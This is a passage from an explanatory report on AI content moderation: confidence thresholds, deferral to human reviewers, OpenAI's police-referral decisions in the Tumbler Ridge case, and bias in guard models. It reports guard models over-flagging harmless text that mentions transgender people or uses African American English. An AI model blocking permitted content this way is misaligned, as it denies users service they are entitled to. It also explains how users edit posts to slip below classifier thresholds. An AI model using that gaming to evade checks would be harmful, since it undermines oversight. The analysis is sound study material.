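A company can also run a small guard on every prompt and pass the doubtful ones to a larger model. Suppose the small guard costs 1 unit per prompt and the large model costs 20. If only prompts that score between 0.1 and 0.9 go to the large model, and 10% of prompts fall in that range, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3 units, compared with 20 for using the large model on every prompt. The second check takes seconds, so the user can wait for it.

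This is a review band with a machine as the reviewer, and the same formulas set its thresholds. Like any review band, it misses harmful prompts that score too low to enter it. Guards that expose no score can't be used this way unless the operator finds another indicator of borderline cases, such as Qwen3Guard's middle label.

A larger model should recognise a zombie process. To resolve an ambiguous request, it would also need more context, such as the whole conversation instead of the last message. It cannot settle a case that the policy leaves open.

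Some similar-looking systems route prompts by subject rather than by uncertainty. Until October 2025, OpenAI's router sent sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to slower reasoning models. It then switched to a faster model that had come to perform just as well on them. A message could be clearly about distress and still be rerouted, so the routing was not based on uncertainty.

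*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards, for areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm, unless it classifies the conversation as clearly benign. The router is at least as large as each specialist, so the design does not save computation by screening conversations with a smaller model. On the researchers' own benchmark, RouteGuard correctly classified conversations as safe or unsafe 89.2% of the time, the same as a single guard trained on the same data. On two datasets not used in training, its best version reached 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the best single guard.

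A system can use disagreement between models, instead of a score, to decide what to escalate. Mo and colleagues had three language models from different companies judge each of the benchmark's 32,460 samples. They accepted a label when all three models agreed on whether the sample was safe and, if it wasn't, on which kinds of harm it involved. The models disagreed on 12,327 samples, or 38%. Many of these disagreements may have been about which of the 15 kinds of harm applied, not about whether the sample was safe. Mo and colleagues gave the disputed samples to people, along with strict definitions and standard examples of each category.

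## Escalation to people: what reviewers can settle

Passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the machine to get it right. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assigns the same penalty to every rejected case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the expected loss from the particular person's decision. They call this method learning to defer and show that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

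### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor for extra tests. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a reject option would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

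Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the decision rule. Let q be the probability of the classifier's likeliest label, and h the probability that the person would label such a case correctly. If every error costs the same and asking is free, the system should defer when

q ≤ h.

With invented numbers, the rule can reverse a reject option with a threshold of 0.8:

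| Lesion | Classifier (q) | Doctor (h) | Reject below 0.8 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 0.65 | 0.55 | doctor decides | classifier decides |
| With pigment | 0.85 | 0.97 | classifier decides | doctor decides |

The fixed threshold gives the doctor the lesion she is worse at and withholds the one she would almost always get right.

Deferring also takes up her time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by adding a fixed penalty for deferring to the loss from the person's errors. With a penalty of 0.1, deferring the pigmented lesion has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13, still less than the classifier's expected error of 0.15. With a penalty of 0.2, the expected loss of deferring rises to 0.23, so the classifier should decide.

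In moderation, h is highest when the reviewer has information the classifier lacks. A classifier given only the text "Full clip of Dan getting slaughtered" may label it with 60% confidence, while a moderator who opens the thread will nearly always be right. Many requests to an AI assistant are also ambiguous without context. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that translating a text, modifying code or building a website could be innocent or abusive depending on context, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*.

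To learn when to defer, a system needs examples with both the true label and the person's decision. Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, "defer", and train it together with the ordinary labels, so the classifier can specialise. In their illustration, the data contain two groups, the person is always right on the larger one, and the classifier can draw only straight boundaries. Training with the person's decisions lets the classifier fit just the smaller group, whereas training alone would make it fit both and probably fail to separate the classes in either. The specialised classifier would presumably do badly on the larger group if reviewers were unavailable.

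There is much less evidence about real moderators. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) used a content moderation data set to study choosing among several reviewers with different specialisms and biases, but the reviewers were synthetic. Mozannar and Sontag used labels from real people in one image experiment. Newer work, some of it cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), addresses missing expert labels and uneven workloads. A moderation team would have both problems, since its reviewers see only a small share of posts.

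All of these methods score the person's answer against a true label. A biopsy can supply that label for a lesion. The only label available for the boxer's photograph is somebody's verdict, so h would measure how well a reviewer predicts it.

Threats of violence are also difficult to review because whether the reviewer was right depends on what happens later. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger.

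### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on February 26. Human reviewers had to decide whether the account had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether it warranted referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

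Press accounts describe a disagreement behind that decision. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law journal article that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The user had described gun violence over several days, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Journal report. Some employees took the descriptions as a sign of real violence to come and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

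In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself, according to Canadian police, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police.

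O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, since a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June under the new criteria. She wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it had probably begun to loosen them before the shooting. She did not mention any recheck of accounts already banned under the older criteria, though a recheck might have brought this one back to a reviewer. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

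### The decision as it looked in June 2025

Anyone who knows about the shooting will find it hard to read the account as the reviewers did. SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that nobody has published the exact text, so outsiders cannot read what the reviewers read.

The classifier worked, at least for the first account. Van Rootselaar's posts reached people eight months before the attack, so neither a more accurate classifier nor a wider review band would have changed who saw them. SFist contrasts the case with that of the man who blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025, after using ChatGPT in his planning. An OpenAI employee checked for his logs only after the explosion.

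The case was difficult partly because a scenario about gun violence can be fiction, a fantasy or a rehearsal. Further context may show which. The local police had some of that context, because they had visited her home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. A referral would have added the scenario to what they knew, but it might still not have prevented the shooting, since they already had reasons to worry about her.

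The standard was also vague. "Imminent" clearly covers an attack planned for tonight but not one planned for ten years' time, and it has no agreed limit in days. Two reviewers who knew exactly what a user intended could still disagree about whether an attack planned for next month was imminent. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so on most readings it was not imminent in June, no matter how real the danger was.

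OpenAI's staff were arguing about this standard at the time. According to Mint, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 and used about ten cases to work out referral criteria. The company was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, and the investigators wanted far more. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company also pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

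One of the ten or so cases concerned a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, and OpenAI had contacted the police about him. The staff also debated a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence he has committed since. The company was right about the Texan and wrong about Van Rootselaar if judged only by the outcomes, which nobody there knew when making the decisions.

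Even an exact forecast would not have settled the argument. Suppose one in 500 accounts as worrying as these belongs to someone who will attack. Referring all of them would mean sending the police to 499 people who won't attack for every one who will. That may well be worth it to prevent a massacre, but investigators and lawyers could agree on that estimate and still disagree about the referral, because the word "credible" doesn't specify how many mistaken referrals are acceptable to prevent one attack.

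OpenAI later reached a different verdict on the June account because it had changed its criteria and no longer expected a user to spell out a plan. The account's messages were the same. Outsiders can't check the company's claim that it would now refer the account, and after eight deaths it could hardly have said anything else. A fairer test would be to give old cases, including the Texan's, to reviewers who don't know how they turned out. Half the reviewers would use the old criteria and half the new, and OpenAI could count how many verdicts differed between the two groups.

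The victims' lawyers deny that this was a borderline case. Their lawsuits allege that OpenAI "knew the Shooter was planning the attack" and chose not to warn anyone, as Mother Jones (2026) reports. If the chat logs support this allegation, OpenAI's leaders failed to apply their standard to a clear case, and the vagueness of "imminent" does not excuse them. The published facts are not enough to establish which of the two accounts is correct.

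### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now handles such cases. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on a violation or ask for a more detailed review. A few cases go to an in-depth investigation that rates the risk by structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

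Each stage adds information or expertise, so the process should resolve many ambiguous conversations. But the standard applied at the last stage still contains the two vague words from June 2025. The flexible criteria let reviewers infer a plan from less evidence, but they don't specify how likely or how soon the violence must be. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry in November that such decisions involve judgment calls by experts on the legal team, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

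On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also did not disclose how many conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them or how many led to charges.

The only available baseline is the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year. Two hundred a quarter is 800 a year, 27 to 53 times as many. Looser criteria, better detection, more users or a different way of counting could each explain much of the rise. HeadTopics says all the referrals concern credible and imminent attack planning, but the category may be wider, since one of the two news stories OpenAI linked to as examples is about cyberstalking in Florida.

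The other example shows how hard it can be to score a referral. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked replies that might have shown how to interpret his messages.

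Some referrals have led to a clearer result. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun. We can't tell from individual successes like this one how many other referrals sent police to someone harmless.

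OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a more exact count for child sexual exploitation, listing 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. A similar count for violence would be more informative if it came with the number of conversations that staff read and what the police found. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to publishing particular measures.

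The October announcement also included rules that apply regardless of the user's intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers. These rules are easier to apply than the "credible and imminent" standard, but they also restrict a student writing about a historical attack. The rule for teenagers relies on a prediction of age instead of a judgment about intent, and OpenAI has published no error rate for that prediction, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

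ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. This adds a response between doing nothing and a ban, but software will have to judge what counts as "fixating", which is also a vague term. OpenAI plans to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, found that parents often received OpenAI's existing alerts late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

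### Who should judge a threat

OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, and according to Van Dort it would have broken no American law either. Both countries allow a company to disclose personal data in an emergency but do not require it to. The US Stored Communications Act permits disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". Companies therefore set their own thresholds. Meta has promised that people will continue to decide on reports to the police, but the promise does not specify what standard they will use.

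Van Dort proposes a reporting duty modelled on the one for child sexual exploitation material. US providers that learn of such material must report it to a national tipline or face fines of up to $850,000, although they have no duty to search for it. Under her proposal, providers would report serious threats to a similar tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. She also cites Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. The EU adopted that law shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so it applies less obviously to private chats with an assistant than to public posts.

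A tipline would take the decision away from a company that has its reputation to protect. It would also receive reports from several companies, which could help with ambiguous cases. But "serious threat" would still be imprecise, and Van Dort accepts that a reporting law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge. The law would have to specify how strong a suspicion must be before companies have to report it, and her experts would then need their own threshold.

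According to SFist, Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that AI companies should probably file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do. This would leave the decision to investigators and lower the threshold for reporting from a credible threat to a suspicion, but it would also give them more weak leads to check. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo compares OpenAI to a therapist, who must give a warning if they know that someone will get hurt. By OpenAI's account, though, its reviewers did not know that anyone would get hurt, so they had to decide how much suspicion was enough to report.

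Courts may push companies towards reporting before legislators do. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits, whose claims include wrongful death and negligence. British Columbia sued in September 2026, asking OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health care and to release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Eight US states sued in October over harm to users, especially teenagers. None of these plaintiffs is someone OpenAI reported by mistake, so the lawsuits mostly push the company towards more referrals.

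### The privacy cost of a human reader

A referral can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. Van Dort warns that a police visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. According to El Observador's *OpenAI admite que revisa conversaciones en ChatGPT*, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report imminent threats against other people but did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

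Human review reduces users' privacy even when no referral follows, because a stranger reads a conversation that the user may have thought was private. People tell assistants about violent fantasies, fears and family quarrels, sometimes as they would tell a therapist. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of a leak, but someone still reads the chat. In the cost model, counting this loss of privacy against each review narrows the band. The loss affects every user whose conversation enters the band, and most of them are probably harmless.

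OpenAI is testing a system for some business customers that detects misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read prompts or answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes the system, called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity. The customer can investigate an alert in its own records and share details if it wants to appeal or explain what it was doing.

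This works when the customer is a hospital whose employee asked an odd but legitimate question, because the hospital can look up the context and has reason to provide it. It would have been little use in June 2025, because Van Rootselaar had no employer or administrator between her and OpenAI. A signal reading "possible violence" would also have left out the sentences that a dozen people read and could not agree about.

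## Who falls into the band: dialect and demographic groups

People whose posts or messages land in the band face the delay and loss of privacy that come with review. A classifier's confidence is often lower for some groups than for others, for example because its training data included fewer examples of their writing. It can also misclassify a group's writing with high confidence, and those mistakes fall outside the band, where no reviewer sees them.

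### When abstaining lowers a group's accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cases from each of two groups and makes 100 errors in group A and 400 in group B. The platform then sets a confidence threshold. The classifier abstains on 200 cases from group A, which removes 80 errors, and on 300 from group B, which removes 100.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 90% | 60% | 75% |
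| Cases set aside | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Errors removed | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Accuracy on the remaining cases | 97.5% | 57.1% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy with evenly spread abstentions | 91.7% | 64.8% | 78.7% |

Abstaining raises average accuracy, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to about 40, and the classifier becomes less accurate on group B. Anyone who looked only at the overall figures would miss both problems and think that abstaining had worked.

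Abstaining raises a group's accuracy only if errors are more common among the cases set aside than in the group as a whole. In group A, 40% of the cases set aside were errors, compared with 10% of all its cases. In group B, 33% of the cases set aside were errors, compared with 40% of all its cases, so abstaining lowered its accuracy. Setting aside 300 of group B's cases at random would have removed about 120 errors and left its accuracy at 60%.

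The last row uses a baseline from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). It keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but removes the same share of each from both groups. On five image and text data sets, real classifiers did worse than this baseline for the group on which they were least accurate.

### Margins and confident errors

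Jones and colleagues explain the result with margins. An answer's margin is the classifier's confidence in it, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Low-confidence answers therefore have margins near zero, and confident errors have large negative margins. Raising the threshold removes the answers near zero and keeps the confident ones, both right and wrong.

Abstaining removes a larger share of the classifier's errors on a group than of its correct answers if the group's margins form a bell curve centred to the right of zero, and a smaller share if the curve is centred to the left. Jones and colleagues prove this for a broad family of symmetric curves. For these curves, more abstention never lowers the classifier's accuracy on a group if it gets at least half of the group's cases right without abstaining, and never raises it if it gets fewer than half right.

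Group B's accuracy starts at 60%, so a symmetric bell curve of margins could not produce its fall to 57.1%. The threshold removes a third of the group's correct answers (200 of 600) but only a quarter of its errors (100 of 400), so the classifier tends to be more confident when it is wrong. In two of the five data sets, the worst-off group was somewhat similar. Its accuracy started above 50%, but its margins had a long tail of confident errors, and accuracy rose and then fell as the classifier abstained more.

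In one of those two, the task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. The model did worst on patients who had fluid but no tube or other device, some of whom may not have been treated yet. The researchers had selected the training images to strengthen the link between devices and fluid, so the effect may be smaller in a hospital.

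Accuracy fell most clearly for blond men in a set of celebrity photographs that the model sorted into blond and not blond. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The model classified fewer than half of blond men correctly, and its accuracy on them fell as it abstained more. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining raised accuracy for every group, but unequally. When the model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

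The data set closest to moderation contains comments on online articles. Its groups depend on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions a Christian identity, not on the writer's dialect or identity. The model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, where it missed violations because it had learned to associate such mentions with harmless comments. Abstaining sometimes raised accuracy on this group slightly and sometimes lowered it.

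Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the training instead of the threshold. They trained models with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples, as ordinary training does. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and their accuracy on the worst-off group improved as they abstained more.

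Accuracy improved only slowly for two groups of comments. The researchers suspected bad labels, and the results looked normal once they dropped comments that only 50% to 60% of raters had called toxic. Some of those labels may have been careless, but a vague word like "toxic" would also produce nearly even splits. If so, the classifier was counted wrong on borderline cases for disagreeing with a narrow majority of raters.

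### African American English in toxicity data

Biased labels can also make a classifier confidently wrong about a group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) reports that in several widely used data sets, tweets with features of African American English tended to have higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They found racial bias with all five sets, and the classifiers tended to flag tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

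Unequal rates alone don't prove that the extra flags were wrong, since the tweets may have differed in content. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* offers better evidence. In its experiment, raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told it was in African American English. This is close to request ambiguity, because a word that is an insult in one dialect can be ordinary in another, and knowing the dialect helps raters tell which meaning is right.

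A review band offers little protection here. If a classifier has learned to associate the dialect with abuse, it may score a harmless tweet at 0.9, above the band. If the test labels come from raters with the same bias, the mistake counts as a correct answer and selective risk looks low. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may also misjudge the tweets that do fall in the band.

### Tests of newer models

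Recent studies have found similar bias at several stages of building a language model. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers during a language model's training. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested how ten language models described people who used the dialect. Nine showed raised negative associations when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. These studies didn't measure moderation verdicts, but they give reason to check those verdicts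 for similar bias.

Guard models have a documented problem with mentions of demographic groups, which is a separate issue from dialect. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on web sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged.

| Guard | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
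| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the sentences. The Qwen3Guard figures also count its "controversial" label as unsafe. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guards flagged. That sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so it overstates how often flags are wrong in ordinary use.

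The audit's most extreme figure is for sentences that mentioned Central Americans. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But a simple blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so many of them may come from pornographic pages. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how often the guard flags ordinary mentions of Hondurans or Guatemalans.

Arabic is useful for testing the effect of dialect because people write formally in Modern Standard Arabic but mostly talk in regional varieties. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into the standard language and five regional varieties, and used Qwen3Guard to judge the models' answers. Karnak, an Arabic model, gave unsafe or controversial answers to 21.5% of the standard prompts and 25.4% of the regional ones, averaged over kinds of harm. Fanar, another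 Arabic model, did so for 11.4% and 12.9%, and a third, ALLaM, showed no reliable change. The rate for Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, rose from 1.4% of all prompts in the standard language to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the regional varieties.

In this test, dialect mostly led to more missed violations, whereas the American studies found more flags. But every prompt was harmful, so the benchmark can't show whether people who write in Moroccan or Lebanese Arabic also get more refusals of innocent requests. It also barely tests the guards on dialect, because 98.5% of the 1,440 answers that Abdelnasser and colleagues had people label were in Modern Standard Arabic, whatever variety the prompt used. Even on these answers, Qwen3Guard matched the human labels only 84.7% of the time, Llama Guard 4 65.3% and PolyGuard 59.0%.

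An older test, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), covered more languages but used smaller models and mostly synthetic text. Three language models rated toxicity in 60 varieties from ten language clusters, including Finnish, Kurdish and Bengali. Accuracy differed between a dialect and the standard variety by an average of about 1.5 points for the most consistent model and 8 for the least consistent. However, the models matched human ratings only about 49% of the time, so the small gaps mainly mean that they did about equally badly on both.

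### Errors, waiting and refusals

The 1,000-case example contains three harms that need different remedies. The first is confident error. In the cases where it does not abstain, the classifier makes 300 mistakes about group B and 20 about group A, and nobody reviews them unless the person affected appeals. Adding reviewers would not help, because these cases never enter the queue.

Cases that enter the review band are delayed and scrutinized. Group B has 300 cases waiting for a reviewer, 200 of which the classifier would have decided correctly at once. Their authors may lose an audience while they wait, and a stranger reads what they wrote. Extra staff can shorten the wait, but a reviewer still has to read each case.

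When no reviewer is available, users whose requests fall in the band get less service. If an AI assistant declines every request that its guard scores within the band, 30% of group B's requests go unanswered, compared with 20% of group A's.

A platform that audited only its review queue would miss the first harm, because no one labels the posts that skip review. To find these errors, the platform has to sample posts it decided automatically and have people who know the dialect check them.

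### Hiding a prediction or adding a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines abstention under British law, in settings where a person makes every decision with a model's help. It compares selective abstention, which hides the model's predictions when they are too uncertain, with selective friction, which always shows the predictions but adds a yellow flag to uncertain ones.

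Both designs measure uncertainty by entropy, which for two labels is

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

H is 0 when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Setting a threshold of about 0.72 on H is equivalent to using the familiar kind of abstention band, with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

Sargeant and colleagues use consumer credit as one of their two case studies. Past discrimination can leave some groups with thin or patchy credit records, which makes the model's predictions about them less certain. Under selective abstention, more applicants from these groups go to a loan officer who has no prediction to work from. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people can therefore go through different processes because the lender has less data on one of their groups.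 Sargeant and colleagues argue that this procedural disadvantage can count as a detriment under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is formally the same for everyone.

They consider friction legally safer, though not free of risk, because the applicant keeps the benefit of the prediction and a court is more likely to find the measure proportionate. It is uncertain whether friction leads to better decisions. People often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and many find statements of uncertainty hard to interpret. The loan officer also has no way to look up whether an applicant will default.

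On a platform, friction would mean showing reviewers the classifier's score with a warning. This might make their verdicts more consistent, but posts would wait just as long. It would not correct the 300 confident errors in group B, because those posts are neither flagged nor sent to a reviewer.

### A separate threshold for each group

Setting different thresholds for each group can help when scores are calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.85 and 850 of them break the rule. The standard language accounts for 900 of the posts, of which 810 break the rule, and a regional dialect accounts for the other 100, of which only 40 do. If a missed violation costs 10, a false block 4 and a review 1, the platform removes any post that is more than 75% likely to be a violation, so with a single threshold it removes all 1,000. Removing a dialect post has an expected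 cost of 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, while reviewing it would cost 1.

A higher removal threshold for the dialect would send those 100 posts to reviewers. The platform would still hold both groups to the same standard, removing posts that are more than 75% likely to break the rule. The thresholds would differ only because the same score corresponds to a different likelihood in each group.

Thresholds that aim at equal results, such as the same share of posts in review, are harder to justify. If the scores are accurate within each group, equal shares require the platform to review some posts that aren't worth reviewing or to skip some that are. Thresholds also do little for group B, whose wrong answers get higher confidence scores than its correct ones. Raising its threshold further might lower its accuracy again, while having the system decide every case would only bring it back to 60%.

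Separate thresholds also require the platform to know which group a case belongs to. Jones and colleagues assume that the model does not have this information when it decides, which is usually realistic. A platform can detect that a post is in Tamil and use a threshold for Tamil, as with group-conditional prediction sets. For African American English, it would need a second classifier to predict the dialect. That classifier would make mistakes, many people switch between dialects, and its predictions would amount to a record of users' probable race. A small group may also have too few labelled posts to set a reliable threshold.

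The legal objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently on purpose. Under the Equality Act, a company can defend a neutral rule with unequal effects if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It generally can't use that defence for treating someone less favourably because of race. Dialect is not a protected characteristic, but it can be so closely tied to race that a dialect threshold might be open to challenge, even if it is meant to correct an earlier bias. A threshold for each language is easier to defend if the platform can show that its scores are less accurate in some languages.

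Group DRO avoids part of this difficulty because it uses group labels only in training and then applies one threshold to everyone. But the accuracy it makes more equal is measured against the existing labels. If raters called harmless tweets in African American English offensive, a classifier that agreed with them equally often in every dialect would still be biased. The platform would therefore first need people who know the dialect to relabel the tweets.

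## How users adapt to thresholds

A classifier learns from posts that people have already written. Once it starts removing posts, people change how they write, so the platform applies its threshold to posts that differ from the ones it used to set that threshold.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses school admissions to illustrate the problem. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help predict which applicants will succeed. But if parents knew that the school counted books, they could fill an attic with unread ones, and the count would no longer predict much. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people make it their goal.

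### Bunching below a threshold

Hardt and colleagues model this adaptation as a game. A designer publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their input before the classifier sees it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so someone who would be rejected gains 2 by getting accepted. They change their input only if doing so costs less than 2, and they choose the accepted input that costs least to reach. The designer wants the verdicts to match what people's original inputs deserved.

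Suppose a platform allows posts that score below 0.30 and sends those between 0.30 and 0.80 to reviewers. Authors will spend up to 10 units of effort to get immediate approval instead of waiting for a review, and each 0.1 they take off a score requires 4 units. They will therefore edit a post if they need to lower its score by less than 0.25. Every post that would have scored between 0.30 and 0.55 ends up just below 0.30. Economists call such a pile-up bunching.

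If the original scores were calibrated and there were 200 posts in every interval of 0.05, the editing has these effects:

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scoring 0.25 to 0.30 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Share of them that break the rule | 27.5% | 40% |
| Posts in the review band | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that break the rule | 55% | 67.5% |

The platform now allows 425 violations that reviewers would have seen, although a manager could mistake the halved review queue for an improvement. Scores just below the threshold are also no longer calibrated, since posts scoring about 0.28 now break the rule 40% of the time.

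The example assumes that editing changes a post's score but not whether it breaks the rule. But if an author blurs a wound, the post may become less graphic, and its lower score may be accurate. A platform that looks only at scores can't tell the two kinds of editing apart.

A designer who expects this behaviour can move the threshold. With the threshold at 0.05, users can get a post under it only if the post would originally have scored below 0.30, so the platform again allows the posts it meant to allow. But users now have to edit 1,000 posts that would have scored between 0.05 and 0.30, at an average cost of 5, and 825 of those posts broke no rule.

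*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the cost to people who deserved acceptance anyway. It also notes that gaming can be easier for one group than another. For example, a studio that edits at half the usual price could bring a post's score down from 0.54 to below 0.05, while someone who has never heard of the threshold would have to wait for a reviewer to look at a harmless post that scores 0.10.

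Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can learn a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples if the cost of a change is the difference between the costs of the two versions. For other kinds of cost, even approximating the best classifier can be computationally intractable.

They tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. Spammers can easily change a message's length, but removing its link defeats its purpose. The method accounted for these differences in difficulty, and it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did little to evade detection and the assumed difficulties were partly wrong. However, the researchers calculated the spammers' responses instead of observing them, using difficulty values that they call "rather arbitrary".

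### Algospeak and the fear of suppression

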